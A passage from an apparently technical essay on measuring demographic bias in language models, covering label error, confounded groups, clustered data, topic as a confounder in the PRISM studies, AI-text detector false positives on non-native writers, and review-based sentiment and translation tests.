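A researcher who knows the error rates, for example from asking some of the people directly, can divide the observed gap by the same factor. This also magnifies the statistical uncertainty, and it works only if mislabelled people receive outputs similar to those the rest of their group receives. That assumption is doubtful when labels are inferred from text. The AAE speakers whom TwitterAAE misses are those whose tweets look least like AAE, and a model probably responds to their tweets much as it does to anyone else's, so leaving them out makes the gap look larger.

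### Groups that the data cannot separate

Even with perfect labels, researchers can't reliably separate the effects of two characteristics that almost always occur together. PRISM has 122 Black participants and 118 who were born in Africa, 91 of them in South Africa. Kearney and colleagues note that the vast majority of the Black participants are from Africa and vice versa, so they did not control for ethnicity when they estimated the effect of birth region. Their estimates for ethnicity do not control for birth region either, so the estimates for Black participants and for participants born in Africa largely describe the same people.

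Including both characteristics in a regression does not make up for this lack of overlap. If the correlation between them is *r*, the variance of each estimate grows by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

With *r* = 0.9, that is 5.3, which makes the confidence intervals 2.3 times as wide.

The best remedy is to recruit Black and white participants from the same country. If that isn't possible, researchers can describe the group more precisely. Results for PRISM's Black participants mainly describe Black people from Africa, especially South Africa, and may not apply to Black Americans. Broad regional categories have a similar problem. In PRISM, 94% of the participants from the Middle East were born in Israel.

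### Groups from different sources

If a study draws each group from a different source, every difference between the sources is also a difference between the groups. The best-known dispute over this problem concerns AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People wrote all the essays, so every one that a detector attributed to AI was a false positive. The average false positive rate for the TOEFL essays was 61.22%. (Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023) gives 61.3%.) Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

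The detectors did far better on the American essays, with accuracy that Liang and colleagues describe as near-perfect. Co-author James Zou was more cautious in Tech & Learning's *AI Detectors Discriminate Against Non-Native Speakers, Says Stanford Research*, saying that most detectors had a false positive rate below 10%.

But the writers differed in more than their first language. The American essays were written by schoolchildren and came from a competition on automated grading. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and were written for an English exam, where candidates may rely on memorised phrases. Most detectors look for predictable wording, and the 18 TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged were significantly more predictable than the others. This supports the explanation that predictable wording triggers the detectors, but it does not show how much of the predictability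 came from writing in a second language and how much from writing for the exam.

The cause matters to anyone who wants to apply the 61% to other non-native writers. It hardly mattered to a university that used one of these detectors on similar essays, because honest writers would have been falsely accused either way.

Later tests compared writers within a single setting. Yang Jiang, a researcher at the testing organisation ETS, and her colleagues built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions exam that both native and non-native English speakers take. The detectors were close to 100% accurate, which limits how much error rates could differ between the two groups. If only 1% of all verdicts were wrong, non-native writers could have a false positive rate of 61% only if their essays made up less than 2% of the test. But these detectors were designed for one exam, so their accuracy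 doesn't show that the seven earlier detectors were fair.

Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools and universities, tested its own detector and found no statistically significant bias against people writing in a second language in texts of at least 300 words. This is weaker evidence, since the company has an interest in the result and finding no significant difference does not prove that the error rates are equal. Turnitin also found that its detector produces more false positives on shorter texts, so a fair comparison requires texts of similar length.

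Another study compared letters to a dermatology journal by authors in the US and in three Asian countries where English is not the main language. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, report that detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human. They object that a US address is a poor sign of being a native English speaker, because many authors there grew up elsewhere. Such mislabelling would shrink any gap between the groups, though the detectors misclassified too few original letters for the gap to be large.

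In *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) restate that after they asked an AI to make the letters more readable, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, whatever the authors' language background. They also found that non-native authors' letters from 2024 were more likely to be flagged as AI-assisted than those from 2020. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a flag on a letter from 2020 is almost certainly an error, while a flag on one from 2024 may be correct. If non-native writers use AI more often to polish their English, a detector that treats everyone's text alike will still flag their text more often.

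These tests do not refute the 2023 result for the detectors and essays it covered, but they show that 61% is not a general error rate for non-native writers and should not be quoted as one for current detectors.

### Several texts by the same person

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations but only 1,396 people who held them, an average of 5.7 each. Conversations by one person tend to resemble each other in subject and style, so a sixth conversation adds less information than a conversation with someone new. If each of *n* texts comes from a person who contributed *m* texts, and the outputs for two texts by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent texts that would carry the same information is

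$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

If the correlation is 0.3, PRISM's 8,011 conversations carry as much information as 8,011 / (1 + 4.74 × 0.3), or about 3,300, independent ones. Ignoring the correlation would make confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of about 1.6. The correlation depends on the model and the question, so researchers should estimate it from their own data.

The problem is worse when a few people write most of the texts. The formula still works if *m* is replaced with Σ*m*ᵢ²/Σ*m*ᵢ, where *m*ᵢ is the number of texts by person *i*. If 99 people contribute one text each and one person contributes 101, then with the same correlation the 200 texts are only as informative as about 12 independent ones, because the average depends so heavily on one person. Keeping one text from each person would leave 100 independent texts.

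Researchers can also average the outputs for each person before comparing groups, which gives everyone equal weight. Or they can use every text and compute clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each person's texts and so avoid overstating the evidence. Kirk and colleagues did this when they compared the subjects that different groups discussed. Alternatively, researchers can add a random effect to the regression, a term that lets each person's outputs be higher or lower than average.

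Kearney and colleagues included such a term when they analysed each question separately. They left it out when they pooled the questions, because its estimated variance was often tiny and it interfered with the fitting. Leaving it out does no harm if the variance is close to zero. But pooling greatly increases the number of answers per person. Adding 102 medical questions to each conversation produces about 817,000 prompts, or 585 per participant. Even a correlation of 0.01 within each person's answers would then make the true uncertainty 2.6 times as large as the uncertainty calculated without the term. A good check is to recompute the gap many times on random samples of people, drawn with replacement, keeping each person's answers together.

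### Two samples designed to limit these problems

Researchers can keep groups from writing about different things by giving them the same text to complete. *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared language models' predictions with people's answers from a cloze test, in which people fill in missing words. The participants reported their own age, gender, education and race.

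The data came from 307 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid tasks. The workers supplied the last word of sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___". Each worker received about a third of a shared pool of 3,085 sentences. Workers could decline to state their identity without affecting their pay, and no more than four did so for each characteristic.

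This design largely removes differences in subject and length, but some groups still had very few people. Only 47 participants were non-white, and Zhang and colleagues divided the sample by all four characteristics at once, into 16 groups of 2 to 51 people. They first measured how often people's answers matched the most popular answer overall. The group averages ranged from 58% to 75%, but the lowest came from a group of three people and the highest from a group of two. The standard error for the group of three was almost 9 percentage points. Within one group of 20, individuals ranged from 34% to 81%.

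The 17 models, all now obsolete, included BERT and GPT-2 and predicted the answers of young non-white men worst. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups ranged from 3.6 to 10 points across models. These gaps are hard to interpret because the highest of 16 noisy averages will always exceed the lowest, even if the groups do not differ. A follow-up, *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?* (2022), used matching sentences in English, French, German and Spanish. It also recorded participants' first language and country of birth, which can help to separate characteristics that would otherwise be confounded.

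Asking people to complete sentences doesn't show how they write naturally. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, used natural writing but controlled its register (the kind of text and the situation it is written for). They collected English tweets from within 25 km of 927 airports around the world and grouped them into more than 86,000 small samples. Each sample had one tweet for each of the same 250 common words, such as "money", "family" and "school".

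For each sample they computed the perplexity of two families of language models, OPT and BLOOM. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* words it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each word after seeing the words before it. The largest OPT model in the study predicted American tweets best, with a perplexity 1.17 standard deviations below the worldwide average. British tweets were 0.84 below it, while Indian tweets were 1.06 above and Malaysian tweets 1.38 above. These models are history too, and had at most about 3 billion parameters.

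The 250 words limit differences in subject but do not remove them, because the samples average about 3,900 words and only about one word in 16 is fixed. Dunn and colleagues note that high perplexity could come from unfamiliar grammar and vocabulary or from unfamiliar place names and local facts. A model trained on text that rarely names Malaysian towns would do worse on Malaysian tweets than on American ones, even if both were written in the same English.

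To test whether the results depended on the particular tweets sampled, the team divided the samples from 153 well-covered places into an earlier and a later half. In about 97% of places, the perplexity of the two halves did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against chance, but not against selection bias, because the same kinds of people could be missing from both halves. Almost any Twitter user in a British city might write in English, but those who do so in an Indonesian city may be more educated or more international than their neighbours. Software that keeps only English tweets may also discard those that mix in the most local vocabulary.

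## Separating the speaker's group from the topic

Even with a good sample and accurate labels, a gap between groups may come from what people write about. Two studies of the PRISM conversations show how hard this is to settle. Kearney and colleagues found many gaps between groups and attributed them to what the models inferred about the user. A year later, Neplenbroek and colleagues asked some of the same questions after the same conversations and concluded that topic was the main cause.

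### The gaps in PRISM

Kearney and colleagues tested two models, Llama3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion). They followed each conversation with each of 534 questions: 102 about medical symptoms, 100 about legal rights, 100 about eligibility for US government benefits, 132 about politically charged facts and 100 about starting salaries. For the salary questions, they recorded the number the model gave. The other questions were yes-or-no, and for these they recorded the probability the model assigned to "Yes" as opposed to "No".

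The first analysis tested each question separately, with a significance threshold of p < 0.05. In some domains, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and white participants, or between women and men. Chance alone would produce significant differences on about 5% of the questions.

They then looked for consistent patterns across all the questions in a domain. Both models suggested lower salaries to non-white participants than to white ones, and to older participants than to younger ones. Llama3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men. The largest of these gaps was just over $400. Both models were also less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits, and more likely to give women answers that fit liberal political views.

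Two features of the design made gaps easier to find. First, the study measured the probability of "Yes", and a rise from 70% to 72% can be statistically significant but would seldom change the answer a user sees. Second, for the medical and legal domains, the researchers chose the versions of each question on which the model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect. The results show that the conversation history can influence answers, but the share of affected questions would probably be lower in ordinary use.

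### What the regression controlled for

For the pooled salary questions, the regression has roughly this form:

$$y_{cq} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{group}} + \beta_{\text{controls}} + \beta_{\text{type}} + u_q + v_m + \varepsilon_{cq}$$

Here *y* is the salary the model suggests for question *q* after conversation *c*, and β_group is the difference between the participant's group and a reference group, such as men. The controls are other demographic characteristics, such as age and ethnicity in the estimates for gender. The estimates for religion control for neither of these. β_type accounts for the type of conversation (unguided, about the participant's values, or about something controversial). The terms *u* and *v* account for differences between questions and between the models participants had originally talked to, and ε is the remaining variation. The pooled regressions have no term for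 the participant, so their confidence intervals may be too narrow.

These regressions have no term for topic either. If the groups discussed different topics and the language models responded differently to those topics, β_group includes the effect of topic, which is the λβ in gap = α + λβ.

Controlling for the type of conversation instead of its topic can't remove much of a gap between groups. Kirk and colleagues asked every participant to hold two conversations of each type, so all groups have roughly the same mix. Topics did vary by type. Participants talked more about abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict when they chose the controversial type, more about job search and religion when they chose values, and more about recipes and travel when unguided. But the topic differences that matter are within each type, where one person asked about finding work and another about faith.

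Kirk and colleagues warned about this problem when they published PRISM. In comparing which models different groups preferred, they gave the example of men asking about aliens more often. If GPT-4 gave poor answers about aliens, men would rate it lower for that reason alone.

Kearney and colleagues attribute the medical gaps to the models' "automatic and hidden implicit inferences of user identity", but they can't establish that from their regression. They acknowledge that they did not analyse which features of the conversations mattered, and that some participants may have stated their identity outright. They estimated something close to a gap in results, adjusted for a few other demographic characteristics.

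### Topic as a predictor of the advice

Neplenbroek and colleagues used 50 questions from each of the five domains and three smaller models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen3.6 (27 billion). Besides PRISM, they used the English conversations in the Community Alignment Dataset. They recorded the model's answer rather than the probability it assigned to that answer, and averaged the results for each participant before comparing groups.

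The gaps between groups were small. Where groups differed significantly in salary, the two furthest apart differed by about $360 on average and by $570.65 at most. In the other domains, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50. Individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000 in salary and by 50 percentage points in the other domains.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The $20,000 is the gap between extremes among thousands of single conversations, while the $570.65 is a gap between averages over many people, and averaging removes most of the variation. Similarly, the gap in average height between women and men is much smaller than the gap between the tallest and shortest people, but it is still real.

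To find out what drives the variation between conversations, the team predicted each conversation's average salary or percentage from its topic, the participant's demographics, other measured features such as politeness, and the frequency of various categories of words. They used ElasticNet, a regression method that shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors towards zero.

Topic was usually the strongest predictor. For Llama's salary suggestions after Community Alignment conversations, the largest topic coefficient was about $4,200 and the largest demographic coefficient was $85. Talk of a tight budget or a job search lowered the suggested salaries. Some other effects are hard to explain. For example, the models were more likely to tell the user to see a doctor after a conversation about pets.

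The exceptions were all for Qwen on PRISM. In the benefits, political and salary domains, some other feature had a larger coefficient than any topic, and in the political domain every topic coefficient was zero. Across the three models, these domains had the largest number of significant gaps between groups, and Qwen had more than either of the other models (42 out of 80 comparisons, against 33 for each of the others). Topic was therefore a weak predictor in some of the settings with the most gaps to explain.

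The team also tested whether models can infer characteristics of the writer. They asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven characteristics of the PRISM participants from single conversations. It did better than always naming the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Gemma and Llama. When distinguishing two groups of equal size, the best probe scored around 70, where guessing scores about 50.

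Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that inferring identity is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences between conversations. That is reasonable, but even weak inference could produce small gaps between groups. Suppose a model correctly identifies 70% of the members of each of two groups, mistakes the rest for members of the other, and adds $1,000 for everyone it places in group B. Group B receives an extra $700 on average and group A an extra $300, a gap of $400, which is about the size of the largest one Kearney and colleagues found. The probes do not prove that this happens, since a model may not use all the information in its activations, and the probes may have relied on topic.

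### Does topic explain the gaps between groups?

Topic can cause a gap only if it affects the answers and the groups talk about different things. Both are true in PRISM. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that women and non-binary participants talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and men more about elections and machine learning. Black participants talked more about religion, participants in Africa more about managing relationships, and older participants more about elections and climate change. Kirk and colleagues tested the links between identity and topic with a regression for each topic, controlling for the type of conversation. They found that 11% of the coefficients were significant at a level where chance would produce 1%.

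Some of these differences in topic match differences in the answers each group receives. Conversations about LGBTQ+ identity lead to more liberal answers, and women and non-binary participants talk more about it and receive more liberal answers. Topic could also explain why Kearney and colleagues' two models often favoured the same groups, since both were given the same conversations. The correlation between the models was 0.68 in the medical domain and 0.81 in the political one. In the legal domain, however, it was −0.52. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that talk of abortion made Gemma's legal answers more favourable to the user and Qwen's less favourable, so the effect of a topic on legal advice can reverse between models.

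Differences in topic explain the age results less well. Neplenbroek and colleagues suggest that models recommend slightly lower salaries to younger people partly because younger people talk more about job search. But Kearney and colleagues, who used the same conversations with other models, found lower recommendations for older people. If talk about job search lowers those models' recommendations too, the difference in topics made the gap between older and younger people look smaller than it was.

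Matching topics to gaps one at a time also makes it easy to overlook the cases that don't fit. A more systematic test is to add topic to the regression and measure how much the demographic coefficients shrink. Neplenbroek and colleagues fitted each regression with and without topic and took the median change for each combination of model, domain and dataset. On average, the coefficients shrank by 14.42%. If topic were the main reason for the gaps, they should have shrunk much more.

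The results for the two datasets make it even less convincing that the groups' choice of topics caused the gaps. If it did, the reduction should be larger in PRISM, where people chose what to talk about, than in Community Alignment, where most conversations began with a randomly assigned prompt. But the average reduction was only about 7% for PRISM, compared with about 21% for Community Alignment. For salaries in PRISM, it was 20% with Gemma, 10% with Llama and 0.5% with Qwen. The coefficients may have shrunk in Community Alignment because topic accounts for so much of the variation in the answers. Removing that variation makes the demographic estimates less noisy, and less noisy estimates of small effects tend to be closer to zero.

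The 14.42% could also understate the role of topic. Both versions of the regression included the word categories, some of which reflect topic, so the version "without topic" already partly controlled for topic. ElasticNet also shrinks coefficients by different amounts depending on which other predictors are present, so a change in a coefficient does not accurately measure how much of a gap has closed.

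The paper's other main piece of evidence is a comparison of pairs of users. The researchers calculated how far apart the answers to two users were on average, depending on whether the users belonged to the same group and whether they discussed the same topic. These are the results for Gemma's salary suggestions:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

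A difference in topic adds $173 to $184 to the average distance between pairs, while a difference in group adds only $3 to $14. Group could still matter, because the average distance barely changes when a group's mean shifts. If group B's suggestions are slightly higher, the distance grows in pairs where the member of group B already had the higher figure and shrinks in pairs where that person had the lower one, so the two effects nearly cancel.

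The size of the remaining effect is easy to calculate if the suggestions follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. Let *D*₀ be the average distance between two members of the same group, and δ the gap between the two groups' means. When δ is small compared with the spread,

$$\text{average distance between groups} \approx D_0 + \frac{\delta^2}{\pi D_0}$$

With *D*₀ = $1,494, a gap of $360 adds only 360² / (3.14 × 1,494), or about $28. The $14 in the table corresponds to a typical gap of about $260 between groups discussing the same topic, and the $3 to a gap of about $130 between groups discussing different topics. So the table is consistent with gaps not much smaller than those the researchers measured directly, even among people who discussed the same topic.

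By the same formula, the $184 corresponds to a typical difference of more than $900 between topics. Topic affects the advice an individual receives roughly four to seven times as much as group does. Comparing the raw distances would overstate this ratio as 13 or more.

Even if topic has a strong effect, it creates a large gap between groups only if their topics are very different. Gemma's figures imply that if half of all conversations were on topics that raise its suggestions and half on topics that lower them, its suggestions would differ by about $1,350 between the two halves. To produce a gap of $360, one group's share of conversations on the favourable topics would have to be 27 percentage points higher than the other's. The groups in PRISM probably differ less than that. When Kirk and colleagues divided the prompts into small sets with similar content, 84% of the sets were at least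 as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them.

There is good evidence that topic changes the advice, but much weaker evidence that topic is the main cause of the gaps between groups. A more direct test would be to calculate the gap within each topic, average those gaps and compare the result with the overall gap.

### Measuring topic

Such a test depends on accurate topic labels. Kirk and colleagues produced PRISM's labels automatically. One program converted each opening prompt into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, another reduced the list to 20 numbers, and a third looked for dense clusters of similar prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then named the clusters. This gave 22 topics covering 70% of the conversations. The other 30% fitted no cluster, and Neplenbroek and colleagues grouped them as one more category. Controlling for that category does little to hold the topic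 constant, because its conversations may be about unrelated subjects.

The labels are also broad. "Job search" could cover both a student looking for a first job and a manager negotiating a move abroad. If one group contains more students, its conversations under that label will still differ from everyone else's. And because the labels are based on the opening prompt, they don't reflect later changes of subject. In one Community Alignment conversation, the user first asks for help with a welcome email to new subscribers, and in the next message asks how many subscribers a YouTube channel needs to make money. The second question may be more relevant to salary advice than the first.

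A more targeted method is to start from a list of topics and search for texts on each one. Caplan, Chakraborty and Goldwasser (2025) did this for Reddit in *SPLITS! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale*. A language model suggested topics and search terms, a search program retrieved matching posts, and a language model checked that each post was about the topic. The collection contains 9.7 million posts sorted into 89 topics and six groups, such as Catholics, teachers and Black users. They built it to study how groups write, but researchers could also run a model on the posts and compare its results across groups within each topic.

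Their counts show how much topic can distort a comparison of dialects. They searched for features of AAE in posts about hip-hop and about professional life:

| | Black users: posts | With AAE features | Other users: posts | With AAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip-hop | 56,000 | 3.16% | 18,000 | 2.00% |
| Professional life | 101,000 | 0.33% | 673,000 | 0.23% |

Within each topic, AAE features are about one and a half times as common in Black users' posts as in other users' posts. With the two topics combined, the rates are 1.34% and 0.28%, so the features look almost five times as common. Most of that difference arises because hip-hop accounts for 36% of the Black users' posts in the table but under 3% of the other users' posts. A study of how a model responds to dialect could go wrong in the same way if it combined the topics, because it would largely be comparing posts about music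 with posts about work.

However, the exact mix of topics may not be typical of Black Reddit users, because Caplan and colleagues identified members of each group by their activity in forums devoted to that group. They acknowledge that this favours people who are highly engaged with that identity online.

Posts with the same topic label can still differ in content. Caplan and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and American students discussed healthy eating. The Chinese students talked about timing, regularity and digestion, while the Americans talked about balancing food groups and avoiding fat and sugar. A researcher studying style would still have to treat this as a difference in content.

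### Holding topic fixed

Once texts have topic labels, the simplest way to control for topic is to stratify, which means comparing the groups within each topic and then averaging the gaps. The calculation is easy to follow and allows the gap to vary by topic, but it can leave few conversations in each one. PRISM's 122 Black participants held about 700 conversations. If 30% of those fell outside the topic clusters and the rest were spread evenly, each of the 22 topics would have about 22. Gemma's suggestions within a topic have a standard deviation of about $1,300, so the average of 22 conversations has a standard error of about $280, nearly as large as the gaps being measured. Averaging over all the topics reduces the noise, but a gap in any single topic would be weak evidence of a real difference.

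Regression makes better use of sparse data. The researcher adds a term for each topic to an equation like that of Kearney and colleagues, so that the group coefficient reflects differences between people who discussed the same topic. This usually assumes that the gap between groups is the same for every topic. If a model favours group A after conversations about job search and group B after conversations about travel, a single coefficient may be close to zero and hide both gaps. Adding terms that let the gap vary by topic solves this, but leaves less data for estimating each gap. Ordinary or mixed-effects regression is also better for estimating a gap than ElasticNet, which may shrink a small but real group coefficient to zero.

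Neither method can control for differences that the labels miss. Researchers can instead assign the topic before people start writing, so that groups cannot differ systematically in how they begin. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this for part of the Community Alignment Dataset, which they describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They had a language model write requests for everyday chatbot uses, such as travel recommendations, writing help and career advice. Paid annotators in five countries then started conversations from these prompts. In the English part, between 23 and 233 conversations share each opening, so researchers can compare groups whose first message was identical.

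Only the first message is fixed. The annotators wrote every later message, and their instructions encouraged them to talk about something important to them. If two people start with the same question about cafés, one may go on to ask about cheap places and the other about luxurious ones, and talk of luxury or tight budgets affects the salaries that models suggest.

The chatbot's messages can also differ between groups. After each message, annotators chose their preferred reply from several that deliberately expressed different values. If groups prefer different replies, their conversation histories will contain different text even when their own messages are similar. Neplenbroek and colleagues found no clear pattern in whether the user's or the chatbot's messages had more influence on later answers, so the replies people choose may matter as much as what they write.

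Assigning prompts also restricts the topics a study can cover. Zhang and colleagues told the language model not to write prompts about politics, physical or mental health, or civil rights, though groups might differ most on these subjects. Assigning prompts doesn't correct imbalances in the sample either. Men made up 69% of the annotators in India but 55% of those in the US, so a comparison of women and men across the English conversations is partly a comparison of the two countries.

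For the characteristics recorded in both datasets, Neplenbroek and colleagues found significant gaps in 48.3% of comparisons on PRISM and 28.3% on Community Alignment. Free choice of topic could explain the higher rate on PRISM, but so could differences in the datasets' participants, countries and group definitions. Community Alignment offers a better test because its annotators worked through assigned prompts and then wrote their own openings, which account for about a quarter of the English conversations. If the gaps were much larger after the annotators' own openings, topic would be a likely cause, since the annotators came from the same pool.

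### Gaps caused by topic still reach users

Neplenbroek and colleagues still consider a gap caused by topic a problem, because the groups receive different advice and the gap is harder to detect than one caused by an explicit mention of identity.

But the cause matters when someone tries to remove the gap. The team told Llama and Qwen to reflect on biases based on the user's characteristics and to keep their advice fair to every group, then repeated the PRISM comparisons in three domains. The number of significant salary gaps stayed at 12, and the average difference between the groups furthest apart rose from $337 to $339. In benefits advice, the number of significant gaps stayed at 10, while their average size rose from 2.17 to 2.47 percentage points. In the political domain, the number dropped from 13 to 1, but the average gap shrank only from 0.73 to 0.60 points, so many of the gaps may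 just have fallen below the threshold for significance.

An instruction to ignore user characteristics might well fail if the model is responding to topic, because the model would not be using those characteristics. It would also fail if the model inferred the user's identity and could not keep that inference from affecting its answers. Telling the model to ignore the earlier conversation when suggesting a salary would address both possibilities, but it would also discard details that some users want the model to remember.

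## Comparing reviews and essays of equal rating

Groups can differ in their opinions as well as their topics. Researchers usually have to infer an opinion from the text, but most online reviews include a star rating, in which the reviewer sums up their own opinion. Some review sites also publish their users' age and gender. Hovy, Johannsen and Søgaard (2015), in *User review sites as a resource for large-scale sociolinguistic studies*, recommend such sites because social media provides plenty of text but seldom reliable information about who wrote it.

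The rating gives researchers a reference label to check the model against. They can also use it to see whether the groups' opinions differ, as they often will, because groups may buy different products, have different standards, or write on different occasions. People who review every purchase will probably give mostly good ratings, while people who write only to complain will give bad ones.

### How the mix of ratings creates a gap

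Suppose a classifier labels reviews as positive or negative. It mislabels 5% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, whoever wrote them (the numbers are invented).

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's error rate | 5% | 20% | |
| Group A's reviews | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| Group B's reviews | 60% | 40% | 11% |

Group A's error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%, and group B's is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. The gap of three percentage points comes entirely from the mix of ratings, so it disappears when the researcher compares the groups on positive and negative reviews separately.

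The same classifier would also distort a comparison of the groups' opinions. It would label 80% of group A's reviews as positive, which happens to be correct, but 65% of group B's instead of 60%. A company using it to measure customer satisfaction would find a difference of 15 percentage points between the groups instead of the real 20.

Reviews with equal ratings can differ in the sentiment their text expresses, which limits what comparing them can show. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of bluntly worded negative reviews and 30% of mildly worded ones from either group. If group A writes three quarters of its negative reviews bluntly and group B only a quarter, the classifier will miss 15% of group A's negative reviews and 25% of group B's.

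That gap has two possible explanations. Group B's reviewers may be just as unhappy but more polite, in which case the classifier misses their complaints because of their style. Or they may give low ratings for smaller problems, in which case their reviews really are less negative and the classifier correctly scores them as milder.

Both explanations are realistic. Wulff and Hardt (2014), in *Can You Trust Online Ratings?*, found systematic differences between Danish and US reviewers in how they express sentiment and how they rate it. Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015), in *Cross-lingual syntactic variation over age and gender*, found that women in several countries were more likely than men to join two verb phrases in their reviews, as in "called the shop and complained". To separate wording from strictness, researchers can ask people to judge the sentiment of each text without seeing its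 rating.

### Reviews by women and men

Much of the data comes from Trustpilot, a website where customers review companies. To turn its reviews into a test, *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2023) counts one star as negative, three as neutral and five as positive, and leaves out two and four. It uses the site's product categories, such as hotels, pets and car lights, as topics. Some reviewers state their gender and age, so a researcher could compare one-star hotel reviews by women with those by men.

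Balancing ratings across the whole test set does not ensure that each demographic group has the same mix of ratings. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' sentiment data contain equal numbers of negative, neutral and positive reviews, but the proportions could still differ between women and men.

In *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, Thelwall (2018) collected TripAdvisor reviews of English hotels and restaurants by UK residents and inferred each reviewer's gender from their first name. He then built sets of reviews by women, by men and by both, each with equal numbers of reviews at all five ratings and no more than one review per person. He also analysed three-star and four-star hotels separately, because guests expect different things of different hotels.

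He trained classifiers to predict the rating from the text. When they were trained on 4,000 of men's and women's reviews of three-star hotels, their predictions correlated at about 0.78 with women's ratings and 0.76 with men's. The difference is small, but it appeared for every type of business and almost every training set. A shortage of text by men cannot explain it, because classifiers trained only on men's reviews also predicted women's ratings better than men's.

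Thelwall found the same pattern with software that scores sentiment from a list of words. In *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (2018), he attributes it to men expressing their sentiment less explicitly, which would mean that men and women word reviews with equal ratings differently. The correlations alone could also arise if men's ratings match what they write less closely.

Balancing the ratings also means that the result describes a different mix of reviews from the original. Reviews with the lowest rating made up only about 6% of the TripAdvisor reviews but 20% of each balanced set. The gap in ordinary use could therefore be larger or smaller than the one Thelwall measured.

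He suggests compensating by multiplying the results for men by a correction factor. This works for only one mix of opinions at a time. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of men's positive reviews and wrongly labels 10% of their negative ones as positive. If half of the reviews are positive, it will report 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%, and the right factor is 1.11. If 90% are positive, it will report 73%, and the right factor is 1.23. A better method is to use both error rates:

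$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{reported share} - f}{s - f}$$

Here *s* is the proportion of positive reviews the classifier labels as positive, and *f* is the proportion of negative reviews it labels as positive. Researchers have to measure both rates for each group.

### Comparing each review with its own translation

Comparing two versions of the same review also holds the author, product and opinion fixed. *You Sound Just Like Your Father* (Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari, 2020) uses this comparison to test whether machine translation changes a writer's apparent age and gender.

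They took about 400 Trustpilot reviews in each of five languages, with ages matched to the national population and roughly equal numbers of women and men. For each language, they trained a classifier on other reviews to guess the author's gender from short sequences of characters. They then applied the classifiers to the original reviews and to translations by Google, Bing and DeepL. The table shows the percentage of reviews classified as written by women when the translation was into English:

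| Original language | True share | Original text | Google | Bing | DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 50% | 48% | 37% | 35% | 35% |
| Italian | 48% | 47% | 37% | 43% | 36% |
| Dutch | 50% | 49% | 47% | 47% | 44% |
| French | 50% | 47% | 49% | 48% | 49% |

The predictions for the original texts, which serve as a control, were close to the true shares, so the classifiers did not simply favour men in every language. The translations from German and Italian made the authors sound more male, while those from French made almost no difference. English translations also made authors sound older. Hovy and colleagues consider unbalanced training data the most likely cause.

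But the control has a weakness, because it used one classifier for the German originals and another for the English translations. The English classifier was trained on Americans' reviews. If Germans of both genders write about products or use a style more typical of American men, it would classify too many of them as men even if the translation were perfect. The results in the other direction fit this explanation. When the researchers translated American reviews into German, the German classifier attributed 58% to 59% of them to women.

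In *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*, Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2021) repeated the analysis of the Italian and German reviews with a second type of classifier and got similar results. They also used a program to paraphrase the English reviews, so they could run the same classifier on both versions. It classified significantly more of the paraphrases than of the originals as written by men. This is better evidence that rewriting itself changes how the author sounds, if the classifier works equally well on paraphrased text.

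These studies measure a shift across all the reviews together. To find out whether translation distorts women's writing more than men's, a researcher would have to calculate the shift for each group and subtract one from the other.

### Spelling and varieties of English

Reviews can also have reference labels other than stars. *Review GIDE* (Laurence, Harris and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find reports of food poisoning in restaurant reviews. The team, at the UK Health Security Agency, labelled 3,069 Yelp reviews by hand and ran three checks for bias with Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters).

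The first, observational check compared 1,127 reviews in standard spelling with 1,329 that contained slang or unconventional spelling. The model was correct on 91.2% of the first group and 91.3% of the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about two percentage points either way, and a difference that large would be noticeable against an error rate of 9%.

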